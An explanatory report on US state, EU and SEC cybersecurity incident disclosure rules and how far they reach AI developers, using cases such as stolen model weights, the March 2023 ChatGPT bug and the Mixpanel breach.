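# Cybersecurity incident disclosure rules and their reach over AI developers

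## Background: breaches, audiences and public companies

Cybersecurity incident disclosure rules are laws that require an organisation to tell someone else when an intruder has broken into its computers. In the United States they come from state legislatures and from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator. The European Union has its own rules, and since 2026 there have also been laws specifically for companies that train the most powerful AI models. Legislators and regulators wrote most of the older rules with stolen identities or misled investors in mind. Few of them were thinking about someone copying a frontier model's weights, so a good test of how far the rules reach is whom the developer would have to tell if that happened.

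A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues treat them as the part of the system that holds its core abilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. But whether the developer must disclose such a theft depends less on how dangerous it is than on who owns the developer and whether the intruder also took personal data.

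### What an AI developer can lose

Weights are only one of the things worth stealing from an AI company. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later study for the same American research organisation, also lists architectural design, training data, operational infrastructure and research know-how. Like any company of its size, an AI company keeps source code, contracts, payroll files and customer accounts. It also holds the text of its customers' conversations with its models, a kind of record few other businesses have in such quantity.

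A developer can keep a model's weight file on a small number of guarded servers, which gives its security staff at least a chance of noticing someone copying it. A stolen copy is immediately useful to a thief with enough hardware, who can run the model and adapt it by further training without having paid for the research behind it.

Research secrets are harder to define. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. The term covers ways of preparing data, training a model, improving it after the main training run, and running it faster or getting better answers out of it. One training recipe may exist as code on a laptop, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, and each copy can be stolen in a different way.

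Stolen training methods can have considerable value. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of better methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen that technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every later model they trained. Only a thief who already had the chips, data and engineers to train models could use the technique this way, and anyone else would have to sell it.

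A secret of this kind can also leak without a break-in. The twenty specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying, and weaknesses in a developer's own staffing and procedures, as highly feasible routes for attackers at all five levels of capability in the study. Some pointed out that the attention mechanism, which most current language models rely on, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A legal duty triggered by unauthorised access to a computer would not apply in such a case. There is also no agreed way to price the loss. The RAND team did not try to quantify what the theft of a particular insight would cost, and left each organisation to decide which of its insights are sensitive. A company that must judge whether a theft is serious enough to disclose therefore starts from its own estimate.

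Customer conversations and employee records are personal data, which roughly means information about an identifiable person, though each law defines the term differently. A chat history may contain a diagnosis or a draft letter of resignation, and a payroll file contains bank details. Training code and data-cleaning methods identify nobody. The usual view is that model weights don't either, but this is arguable because language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and researchers have extracted real names and contact details from them. Some training data is personal data, since text gathered from the web contains a lot of information about real people. The theft of one employee's tax form might therefore trigger a legal duty that the theft of an entire frontier model would not.

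An intruder can also harm a developer without stealing anything. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data) from integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (the owner can still use it). The RAND work on insights deals almost entirely with confidentiality. But an intruder could instead attack integrity, by altering training data so that a model behaves badly in some rare situation, or availability, by encrypting a developer's servers and demanding a ransom. A rule that counts only exposed records will miss both attacks, because neither requires anything to leave the company.

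### Who hears about it, and four questions to ask

Under disclosure laws, a company may have to report an incident to one of three audiences but not the other two.

Public disclosure means publishing information about an incident where anyone can read it, such as in an SEC filing. Investors and customers learn of the breach, as do rival developers who may face the same attacker. The attacker also learns that the company has noticed the breach.

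A confidential report goes to a government body that does not release it. Officials can investigate or warn other likely targets without naming the victim, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported the incident or what the officials did about it.

Individual notice is sent to the people whose personal data the intruder exposed, so that they can take practical steps such as changing a password or monitoring a bank account. It need not cover how the intruder got in or what else the company lost.

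When a model's weights are copied, the developer cannot notify the people at risk individually, because they are the people a misused model might one day harm, and nobody can identify them in advance. The developer can still notify the public or the government, and much of the dispute over AI developers concerns the choice between those two. Contracts may also require notice to others, such as insurers, cloud providers and large business customers, but outsiders rarely see those terms.

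Four questions are enough to describe any of these regimes and compare it with another: what triggers the duty, who the audience is, what the deadline is, and whether the public eventually learns anything.

The main difficulty is usually determining whether an incident triggers a duty to disclose. A law can base that duty on the kind of data, the kind of event, or the degree of harm, so the same intrusion may meet one law's test but not another's. When the test is harm, the company that suffered the breach nearly always makes the initial assessment.

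The effect of a disclosure deadline depends on when the clock starts. Suppose an intruder copies a file on 1 March, an engineer notices on 20 March, and the company's lawyers conclude on 15 April that the matter is serious. A ten-day limit expires on 11 March if it runs from the theft, before anyone at the company knows about it. It expires on 30 March if it runs from the discovery, and on 25 April, almost eight weeks after the theft, if it runs from the lawyers' conclusion. A rule with a shorter limit can therefore lead to later disclosure if its clock starts later.

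How much the public learns from a disclosure is a separate question from who receives it. A company that writes to a hundred thousand customers should expect a journalist to see the letter. An agency that receives reports in confidence may later publish totals, a summary with the names removed, or nothing. A public filing may contain so little detail that readers learn only that something happened.

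### Public and private companies

Public companies, meaning those whose shares the general public can buy, have the heaviest duties of public disclosure. A private company sells its shares in negotiated deals, mostly to investment funds, other companies, wealthy individuals and its own staff. It goes public by offering shares to investors at large in an initial public offering (IPO), after which the shares trade on an exchange.

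In the United States, companies go public through the SEC. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document in which a company describes itself to prospective buyers of its shares. The draft gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review," but it remained private for months afterwards. A company that completes the process becomes a registrant and must file regular public reports with the SEC. Companies can also become registrants in other ways, such as when their shares become widely enough held, but for AI developers the IPO has been the relevant step.

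The rules treat the two kinds of company differently because their investors are in different positions. Managers always know more about a business than the people who put money into it. A fund about to invest a billion dollars can ask for documents, send in its own accountants, and walk away or push the price down if it dislikes what it finds. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dealt with investors of this sort in autumn 2026. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026), which draws on reports in the *Financial Times*, describes how the company set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion and had to cut its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion. Some of the company's critics complained that its annualised figures were ambiguous. Even investors who can bargain may not get good information, but they can withhold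 their money.

Somebody buying ten shares on a phone has no such leverage, and there are many such buyers. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic reserved up to a fifth of the shares in its offering for retail investors, or ordinary individuals. After the Wall Street crash, Congress addressed the imbalance with two statutes, passed in 1933 and 1934, that required companies selling securities to the public to publish what investors need to know. Publication also puts buyers and sellers on a more equal footing. Without it, insiders who know that a company has lost its most valuable file can sell their shares to people who do not.

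These duties exist to protect investors, which explains both their strength and their limits. The test is whether information is material, meaning substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. Harm to anyone else counts only so far as it affects the value of the investment. The duties also depend on whether a company's shares are listed, regardless of what data it holds. OpenAI told investors that 1.2 billion people use its products every week, and it expects revenue of $35 billion for 2026, but because it is not listed, it has to make fewer regular disclosures than a listed chain of garden centres.

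### Who owns the main developers in December 2026

Google, Microsoft and Meta develop their models within corporate groups that have been publicly traded for years. The other three leading American developers were all private at the start of 2026, but two have since become subject to the SEC's reporting rules.

| Developer | Owner | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Division of a listed company |
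| Microsoft AI | Microsoft | Division of a listed company |
| Meta's AI laboratories | Meta | Division of a listed company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX | Part of a company that listed in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Its own shareholders | Listed in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Its non-profit foundation, Microsoft and other investors | Private |

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, never listed under its own name. Early in 2026 it merged with his rocket company SpaceX, which was also private then. SpaceX went public in June and raised $75 billion, according to Ruwitch's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reported that the AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, five months after the merger. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic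 shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

OpenAI was expected to be the third big AI flotation of the year, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled that out in September. *OpenAI will not go public this year* (Taipei Times, 2026) reports that he cited the risk of AI causing human extinction. Kitson gives a more commercial explanation, that Anthropic's flotation had put pressure on OpenAI while investors were growing sceptical of AI spending. Both explanations may be true. Kitson puts the expected listing in the first half of 2027. For the purposes of this report, OpenAI remains a private lab for now because it is not a registrant and no registrant owns it, although Microsoft holds a large minority stake.

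Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China also built their models with private money, and American investor-protection law would reach them only if they sold securities in the United States. DeepSeek also shows that ownership has little to do with technical importance. Its models came close to leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite as an example of clever methods making up for scarce hardware.

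A developer's ownership can change while the files on its servers stay the same. If someone had copied Grok's weights in May 2026, the company that held them would have had no public shareholders to inform. By July, a registrant owned the same file on the same machines.

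## Breach-notification laws for personal data, from 2002

In April 2002 an intruder broke into a California state data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 public employees, including the governor. The centre's staff took about a month to notice, and the employees did not learn of it until weeks later. Later that year the state legislature passed SB 1386, the first American law to require companies to tell people when somebody had taken their personal data. It came into force in July 2003.

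Little changed outside California until ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, discovered that it had been selling people's records to criminals posing as small businesses. The criminals had opened customer accounts and paid for the files, without hacking the company. In February 2005 ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians, because only California had a law requiring it to. Attorneys general in other states asked why their residents had received nothing, and within days the company agreed to notify about 110,000 more people. State legislatures responded by passing notification laws. More than thirty states had one by the end of 2006, and the last two, Alabama and South Dakota, passed theirs in 2018.

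Congress has debated a general breach-notification law many times without passing one, although separate federal rules cover hospitals and banks. Companies therefore have to work with fifty state statutes, and which one applies usually depends on where the affected person lives. An AI developer with users in every state may need to consult all fifty after a single intrusion.

### How California's law works today

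California has amended its statute repeatedly. The current text covers any business that operates in the state and owns or licenses computerised data containing personal information, according to an outline by the law firm Mintz. It applies to both private and publicly traded companies, so OpenAI has the same duties under it as Google.

Personal information has a narrow meaning in this statute. It is a person's name together with at least one item from a list:

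- a Social Security number
- a driving licence, passport or other government identity number
- a bank or card number, with whatever code opens the account
- medical or health insurance information
- biometric data such as a fingerprint, or genetic data
- records from number-plate cameras

A username or email address also counts if the password goes with it, even without a name.

Most of what an AI developer knows about its users is not on the statute's list. A draft resignation letter contains no listed item, but a named user's account of her diabetes may well contain one, because the statute's definition of medical information includes medical history and physical condition. If ten million transcripts were stolen, the developer would have to search them all to determine whom it must notify, or else notify everyone.

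A business must notify people when an unauthorised person acquires their personal data, or when it reasonably believes this has happened. It normally does not have to notify anyone if the data was encrypted, unless the intruder probably has the key as well. California has no exemption for breaches that the company itself considers harmless.

*SB 446*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the latest amendment, explains that the letter notifying people of a breach must be in plain language and titled "Notice of Data Breach". It must cover what happened, what information was involved, what the company is doing and what the recipient can do. If the company was the source of a breach that exposed Social Security or driving licence numbers, it must also offer a year of free identity-theft protection. A company that would have to contact more than half a million people can use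 email, a prominent notice on its website and the statewide media instead of individual letters. A breach at a popular chatbot could easily affect that many people, and the notice would then be public from the first day.

For two decades, California law set no number of days and required only that companies avoid unreasonable delay. SB 446, which the governor signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives companies 30 calendar days to notify affected Californians after discovering a breach or hearing of it from someone else. Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025) lists two exceptions, one for the legitimate needs of law enforcement and one for the time necessary to determine the scope of the breach. The second is generous, since working out what an intruder took is often the slowest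 part of an investigation.

If the breach affects more than 500 Californians, the company must also send the state attorney general a sample of the letter. Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements* notes that SB 446 also set a deadline for this step, 15 days after the company notifies consumers. The attorney general posts the samples on a searchable public website, with the company's name and the date of the breach. For the intrusion of 1 March that an engineer notices on 20 March, the letters would be due by 19 April and the sample by 4 May at the latest, so an outsider could read about the breach roughly nine weeks after it happened. The website comes closest to public disclosure of anything in these laws, and it covers private labs as well as listed companies.

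AI developers also hold a lot of data that belongs to other businesses, such as hospitals and banks that use a model in their own software. If that data is breached, the developer has to tell its customer, and the customer has to tell the individuals. A patient whose records leaked from an AI company's servers might therefore get a letter only from the hospital.

### How other states differ

State laws agree on the basic design but diverge on nearly every detail that a lawyer would need during an incident.

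| State | What the intruder must have done | Deadline for telling individuals | When state officials must hear | Exemption for low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Acquired the data | 30 days from discovery | Over 500 residents | None |
| New York | Accessed or acquired the data | 30 days from discovery | Any number of residents | Narrow, for accidental disclosure by authorised people |
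| Texas | Acquired the data | 60 days from determining that a breach occurred | 250 residents or more | None |
| Florida | Accessed the data | 30 days from determining that a breach occurred | 500 residents or more | Yes, after consulting law enforcement |

New York is the strictest of the four in most respects. Its SHIELD Act of 2019 extended the duty to cover access alone, so a company must notify people even if the intruder only viewed their files. An amendment in December 2024 introduced the 30-day limit and removed an allowance, which California has kept, for companies still working out what had happened.

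Many other states set no fixed number of days, and many let a company withhold notice if it investigates and concludes that the breach is unlikely to harm anyone, a conclusion it has an incentive to reach. These differences matter more for a small breach, which may fall below every state's threshold for notifying officials. In a large breach, the company tends to notify everyone on the timetable of the strictest state with affected residents.

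### The European approach

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, defines personal data much more broadly. The definition isn't limited to a list of sensitive items, so a chat transcript linked to a user's account is personal data whatever it contains. A breach includes accidental loss, alteration and destruction as well as theft, so a ransomware attack that locks user records can count as one.

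Article 33 requires a company to notify the data protection authority, the national regulator for privacy, without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Since few companies understand an intrusion after three days, they may send what they know and add the rest later. Article 34 requires the company to tell the affected individuals without undue delay, but only if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. Encryption can again remove this duty. For the intrusion that an engineer notices on 20 March, the authority would expect a notification by 23 March, almost four weeks before California's letters are due.

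Neither article requires general publication. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the company must make a public announcement instead. Authorities also release annual totals, but notifications under Article 33 are otherwise confidential in practice. Europe has no counterpart to the California attorney general's website. As a result, the public can look up fewer breaches in Europe, although regulators there hear about more of them, and sooner.

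In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. It would extend the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and require notification to the authority only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. Hickman, a lawyer at the law firm White & Case, welcomes the longer deadline but expects it to make "very little difference for most companies", because their first reports would still be very general (White & Case, 2026).

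The higher threshold would matter more. At present the authority learns of many breaches that the company considers too minor to mention to its users. Under the proposal the two thresholds would be the same, so a company that wrongly judged a breach to be low-risk would tell neither the authority nor its users. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, kept both changes and justified the threshold as a way to reduce the burden on companies. It also kept the duty to document every breach internally, so an authority could still find an unreported one if it had a reason to look. The EU's data protection board would draw up lists of circumstances that do and don't count as high risk. The board and the EU's data protection supervisor back the breach proposals, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification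 Omnibus* (2026), a set of conference slides, even though authorities would lose many reports. Authorities across Europe receive several hundred notifications a day, many of them about misdirected emails.

None of this is law yet, so the 72-hour rule still applies. The member states were due to settle their position at the end of June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The member states agreed on a position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they want companies to send reports through one national entry point in each country, rather than the single European one the Commission had wanted. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, and the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital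 Omnibus* reports that the Parliament paused its work after a split within its largest political group.

### Stolen weights and leaked chat titles

If an intruder copies a frontier model's weights and nothing else, California's breach-notification law does not require the developer to notify anyone, because the weights contain none of the data elements the law lists. The other states use similar lists, so the result is the same there.

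It is less certain whether the GDPR would require notification, since it has no list. That depends on whether the weights themselves contain personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about this. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores none. The European Data Protection Board said more cautiously that December that it depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the particular model. The June draft from the Council of the EU leans towards the Board's view, since it calls for safeguards over personal data that a model residually retains. A thief with the weights can also probe them for as long as he likes, without the filters that a developer puts around its public service. So a developer in Europe might have to notify its regulator if its weights were stolen, but the reason would be personal data the model had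 memorised, such as a few phone numbers, and the report would stay confidential.

An intruder who reaches a model's weights through an engineer's account will probably pass through email and personnel files on the way, and those contain types of personal information listed in breach-notification laws. The developer would then have to send notices to its staff. But the notices only have to describe the personal information involved, so a company could accurately report a stolen payroll file without mentioning the model.

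At the other extreme, an incident at OpenAI in March 2023 involved no attacker. ChatGPT kept user information in a cache, which it reached through a shared pool of connections. Because of a bug in open-source software, a request that ChatGPT cancelled at the wrong moment could leave its answer in the connection, and the next person to use that connection might receive it. On 20 March, a change to OpenAI's servers caused a surge in cancelled requests. Some users saw the titles of strangers' conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline.

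Four days later OpenAI published an account of the bug and disclosed that, for about nine hours, it could also have exposed payment details of 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers active at the time. These details included names, email and billing addresses, and the type, last four digits and expiry date of their cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI said it was contacting those subscribers.

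California's statute probably did not require notification, because neither a chat title nor the last four digits of a card is a listed item. Under the GDPR, accidental disclosure of personal data is a breach, so the duty to notify depended only on how much risk the disclosure created. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, concluded that OpenAI should have notified it. Gupta (2024), in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, puts the number of Italian users affected at about 440.

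The Garante had already ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023, ten days after the incident, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. In November 2024 the Garante decided to fine OpenAI €15 million and order it to run a six-month public information campaign. The failure to notify was one of several charges. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, lists the others as training models without a legal basis, shortcomings in the privacy policy, the absence of age checks and failure to run an earlier information campaign. The size of the fine is therefore a poor guide to the penalty for an unreported breach alone.

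The Court of Rome suspended the decision by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, so it cost OpenAI nothing. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which concerned whether the Garante had the right to decide the case. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in the EU deals with the authority of that country as its lead regulator. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out that OpenAI had no European establishment when the breach occurred. The company later set one up in Ireland, and the Irish authority took over as lead regulator. The court held that this had left Italy without jurisdiction.

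The judgment did not settle whether OpenAI had to notify Italy in 2023, but it suggests a weakness in how Europe enforces the 72-hour rule against newcomers. A company with no European office has to deal with the authority in every country where it has affected users, and each may investigate. If the company opens a European office before they finish, those investigations can lapse. Most AI developers released their products in Europe before opening an office there.

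OpenAI's best-known breach notice since then also concerned data of limited sensitivity. In November 2025 an intruder stole records from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse traffic on its site for software developers. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and shared the stolen dataset with OpenAI on 25 November. OpenAI published a notice the next day and emailed the customers concerned. The records contained names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no passwords, payment details or conversations. Again the data probably fell outside California's list, in which case OpenAI did not have to give notice under state law. It told customers that the data could help someone write a convincing fraudulent email, which is a practical reason to notify people whether or not the law requires it. A company's speed in notifying customers can depend on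 its suppliers, and here OpenAI waited 16 days for the dataset.

### Whether the laws work

Legislators hoped that people notified of a breach would protect themselves and that companies would spend more on security to avoid having to send notices. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, explains the second effect in economic terms. When a company loses customer data, its customers bear much of the cost, and a duty to notify them shifts some of that cost back to the company.

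The best-known test of the laws, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), used reports of identity theft that consumers had made to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. Because states adopted their laws in different years, the study could compare the change in identity theft in states that had just passed a law with the change in states that had not, while allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. It found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. Schneier reported that an earlier version of the study, which covered 2002 to 2007, had put the reduction at only about 2 per cent.

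A few per cent is a small effect, but notification laws could not have had a very large one. Romanosky and colleagues estimated that corporate breaches caused at most 35 per cent of known identity thefts. The rest came from sources such as stolen wallets and dishonest relatives, which the laws do not cover. The data may also understate the benefit, because people who get a breach letter are more likely to check their accounts, discover a fraud and report it. A law could therefore reduce thefts while increasing complaints. The 6.1 per cent figure is best treated as rough because the two versions of the study gave different estimates.

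An average over all states also mixes strong laws with weak ones. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari objects that scholars have mostly treated the laws as if they were all alike, when some require reports to regulators, some let victims sue, and each sets its own threshold of harm. Using identity-theft report rates going back to 2000, Kesari applied a method called synthetic control, which compares each state that passed a law with a weighted average of states that had not yet passed one. The weights are chosen so that the average matches the state's earlier record. This is a fairer comparison than a plain average of the other states, and it lets researchers test which kinds of law work. For AI developers, that is more useful to know than the average effect of all the laws, because a new law could copy the provisions that matter.

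There is less evidence on how companies respond. In 2007, a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley interviewed a handful of chief security officers, who said the laws had got executives' attention and encouraged encryption. The effect on encryption is to be expected, since the laws exempt encrypted data, but security officers may also have an incentive to credit the laws if they want larger budgets. In 2019, the economist Raviv Murciano-Goroff used a more objective measure, the age of the software on companies' web servers, reasoning that firms that take security seriously install new versions promptly. He found that the laws had led firms to run only slightly newer software. This does not suggest a large change in security, though web servers are a small and visible part of a company's defences, and firms may have spent the money elsewhere.

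Every state has a breach-notification law, but *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether these laws work "far from settled". It says they should work mainly through reputation, with companies protecting data because they fear losing customers after a disclosure. That fear depends on customers noticing the notification letter, blaming the company and being able to switch to another. After two decades of such letters, many Americans throw them away unread.

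## The SEC's 2023 rules and how they work

A breach can cost shareholders a lot of money even if it exposes no personal data, and notification letters don't help them. The SEC's 2023 rules require a registrant to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The duty applies regardless of what the intruder took, so unlike the state laws, it can cover stolen model weights.

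### From guidance to a rule

Before 2023, no SEC disclosure rule for public companies mentioned hacking. In October 2011 the staff of the Division of Corporation Finance, which reviews company filings, published guidance that acknowledged this but said several existing rules could still require a company to discuss a cyber incident. For example, a breach that had hurt sales belonged in management's discussion of the company's results, and a lawsuit over the breach under legal proceedings.

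The commissioners issued their own guidance in February 2018. They covered the same topics and added that companies should consider barring insiders from trading between an incident and its disclosure. They also encouraged companies to announce incidents on Form 8-K, the report a registrant files when something important happens between regular reports. The guidance is still in force.

Disclosure improved, but no rule required companies to announce an incident when it happened. The SEC (2023) reported in its adopting release, which contains and explains the final rules, that public companies disclosed 28 breaches in 2011 and 188 in 2021. In 2021 they took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and another 80 to disclose it. Some companies disclosed incidents in an annual report, some on Form 8-K and others only on a website. Some never said whether they considered the incident material,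 and some filed a Form 8-K for incidents they called immaterial. When a company disclosed nothing, investors could not tell whether an incident had occurred.

Delay also gives employees, suppliers and the attacker time to trade on the information before it is public. The SEC cited a study in which companies' shares did 0.84 per cent worse than comparable shares, on average, in the three days after news of a cyberattack, a loss of about $495 million per attack. One commenter objected that many shares move by that much on an ordinary day. The SEC replied that the figure already allows for movements in similar shares. The average effect is real, but in any single case it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

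The SEC proposed new rules in March 2022. Gensler (2022), then chair of the SEC, described a "basic bargain" in *Statement on Proposal for Mandatory Cybersecurity Disclosures*, in which investors choose their risks and companies raising money from the public keep them informed. The SEC received more than 150 comment letters and adopted a narrower version of the rules on 26 July 2023 by three votes to two. Cooley PubCo (2023) reported that Gensler compared losing millions of files to losing a factory in a fire, since either may be material to investors.

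The proposal would have made a company state whether an incident was continuing, whether it had fixed the problem, and whether anyone had stolen or altered data. Many commenters warned that such details would help attackers, and the SEC dropped all three requirements. It also dropped a requirement to disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise. Some commenters wanted the SEC to require companies to disclose losses of intellectual property, but it left each company to decide whether such a loss was material enough to mention. A developer whose weights had been stolen would have had to tell the public under the proposal that an intruder had taken data, if it knew, but under the final rule that depends on the developer's own analysis of whether the theft is material.

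### What counts as an incident

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K contains the duty to announce incidents. Under the rules, a cybersecurity incident is an "unauthorized occurrence", or several related ones, that happens on a company's information systems or makes use of them. It must also jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or of the information they hold. An attack can therefore qualify as an incident even if the intruder takes nothing.

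Several commenters asked the SEC to replace "jeopardizes" with a phrase that required actual harm. The SEC refused, partly because a company whose intellectual property is stolen may suffer no harm that day but foresee that harm will follow as the thief sells the information. In the SEC's view, the company can judge the theft material before the sale or the harm occurs.

Accidentally exposing customer data also counts as an incident, and the company must consider whether it was material. The ChatGPT bug of March 2023 would have met the definition if OpenAI had been a registrant and the rules had been in force. However, OpenAI might well have concluded that a few hours of leaked chat titles and partial card details were not material.

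The rules define information systems as electronic resources "owned or used by the registrant". Commenters wanted to limit this to systems the company owns or controls, since it may know little about what happens on other systems. The SEC answered that a company could then avoid the rules by contracting out all its computing. Many AI developers train and run their models on rented servers, so a theft of weights from a cloud provider's data centre is an incident for the developer and possibly for the provider. One, both or neither may have to disclose it, depending on how each is affected.

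A company does not normally have to investigate a supplier beyond their usual channels of communication, so it may have to wait for information, as OpenAI did with Mixpanel. The rule also has some indirect reach over private labs. If a listed bank relied on a private lab's model and a breach at the lab caused the bank material damage, the bank would have to file a report, even though the lab would not.

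The SEC originally proposed that companies add up individually immaterial incidents and disclose them once they became material together. Companies complained that they would have to record every trivial event. The less demanding final rule refers instead to a series of related occurrences, which covers cases such as one attacker making many small intrusions or several attackers exploiting the same flaw. The first case could include the theft of research secrets, since an intruder might copy only a few documents at a time.

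### When an incident is material

The SEC declined to write a special definition of materiality for cybersecurity and relied on the one the Supreme Court had developed for securities law in general. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), shareholders had voted to sell their company's assets to its largest shareholder, and another shareholder sued, arguing that the documents sent out before the vote had omitted important facts. A lower court had held that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too easy to meet and would lead cautious managers to bury shareholders in trivia. It instead required "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important", and explained that the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

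*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied this test to events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger was announced sued the company. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its likely size relative to the company. Suppose that a developer worth $10 billion loses control of its model weights and estimates a one-in-ten chance that a rival will use them to take business worth $2 billion. The expected loss is $200 million, or 2 per cent of the company's value. The Court set no percentage at which a loss becomes material, so the company would still have to use its judgement.

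The Court also observed in *Basic* that a company does not mislead anyone by staying silent unless it has a duty to speak. Before Item 1.05 created such a duty, therefore, a company did not have to announce a breach just because it was material.

Some commenters asked for a numerical threshold, such as a percentage of revenue. The SEC refused because some serious harms are hard to quantify. It listed damage to a company's reputation, customer or supplier relationships, and competitiveness, as well as possible lawsuits or regulatory action. Lost competitiveness is the most obvious of these for an AI developer. If someone stole a training method that had given it a year's lead, it could lose that lead even though its customers might never notice the theft. The SEC also repeated the Supreme Court's advice in *TSC* to resolve doubts in favour of investors.

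The materiality test still measures importance to an investor in a particular company. The same theft can be material to a small developer and immaterial to a very large one, however dangerous the stolen model is. In *Cybersecurity Disclosure*, Gerding (2023), then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, defended the test on practical grounds, since some companies are attacked every day.

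### The four-day clock

A company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. The proposed rule had required a decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", which commenters feared would push companies to decide before they knew enough. The final rule doesn't set a number of days for the decision or specify who makes it, so it may be the board, a committee or one or more officers.

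The SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay. A board committee cannot delay its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to gather its members. A company cannot rewrite its procedures during an incident to give itself more time. It also cannot wait for a complete investigation if it already knows the intruder reached its "crown jewels", the information the business depends on most.

Once the company decides that the incident is material, it has four business days to file. Other events reported on Form 8-K, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of a chief executive, have the same deadline, and the SEC saw no reason to treat a breach differently. The timeline below sets the earlier example of a theft in 2026 and assumes that the developer is a registrant.

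| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sunday 1 March | An intruder copies the weights |
| Friday 20 March | An engineer notices, and the company must start assessing whether the theft is material |
| Wednesday 15 April | The company decides that it is |
| Tuesday 21 April | Form 8-K is due |
| Tuesday 12 May | The company works out the likely effect on its revenue, which it could not estimate in April |
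| Monday 18 May | An amended Form 8-K is due |

The public would learn of the theft 51 days after it happened and 32 days after the engineer noticed it. The fixed deadline accounts for only four business days of that wait. Most of the wait came from the 26 days between discovery and decision, which the company might struggle to justify. If the engineer could see on 20 March that the weights of the company's main model were gone, the crown-jewels example suggests that the company should have decided much sooner. A decision on Monday 23 March would have made the filing due that Friday, almost four weeks earlier.

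If a company decides on a Saturday that an incident is material, the four business days start on and include the following Monday, so the deadline is the same as if it had decided on Friday.

Other laws may make the incident public first. If the intruder had also taken payroll records, California law would require letters to employees by 19 April, two days before the Form 8-K was due. A company may also warn the government or other likely victims before it has decided whether the incident is material. The SEC stressed that doing so does not amount to a finding of materiality.

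### What the filing must contain

The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's "nature, scope, and timing" and the incident's material impact, or reasonably likely material impact, on the company, including its finances. It may leave out technical details about its systems, weaknesses or planned response that would hamper that response.

Item 1.05 does not specifically require the words "model weights", so a developer could try to report only that someone had gained access to proprietary information. But if the company judged the incident material because the intruder copied its main model, it would probably have to mention the model to describe the material aspects of the theft. A company that was more worried about a stolen customer list could leave the model out more easily.

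If the company does not yet know something the rule requires it to disclose, it must say so in the filing. It must then file an amendment within four business days after the information becomes available or after the company, again without unreasonable delay, determines it. The company need not report every later discovery, but it may have to correct a statement that it later finds was untrue when made. Courts disagree about when it must update a statement that became misleading afterward.

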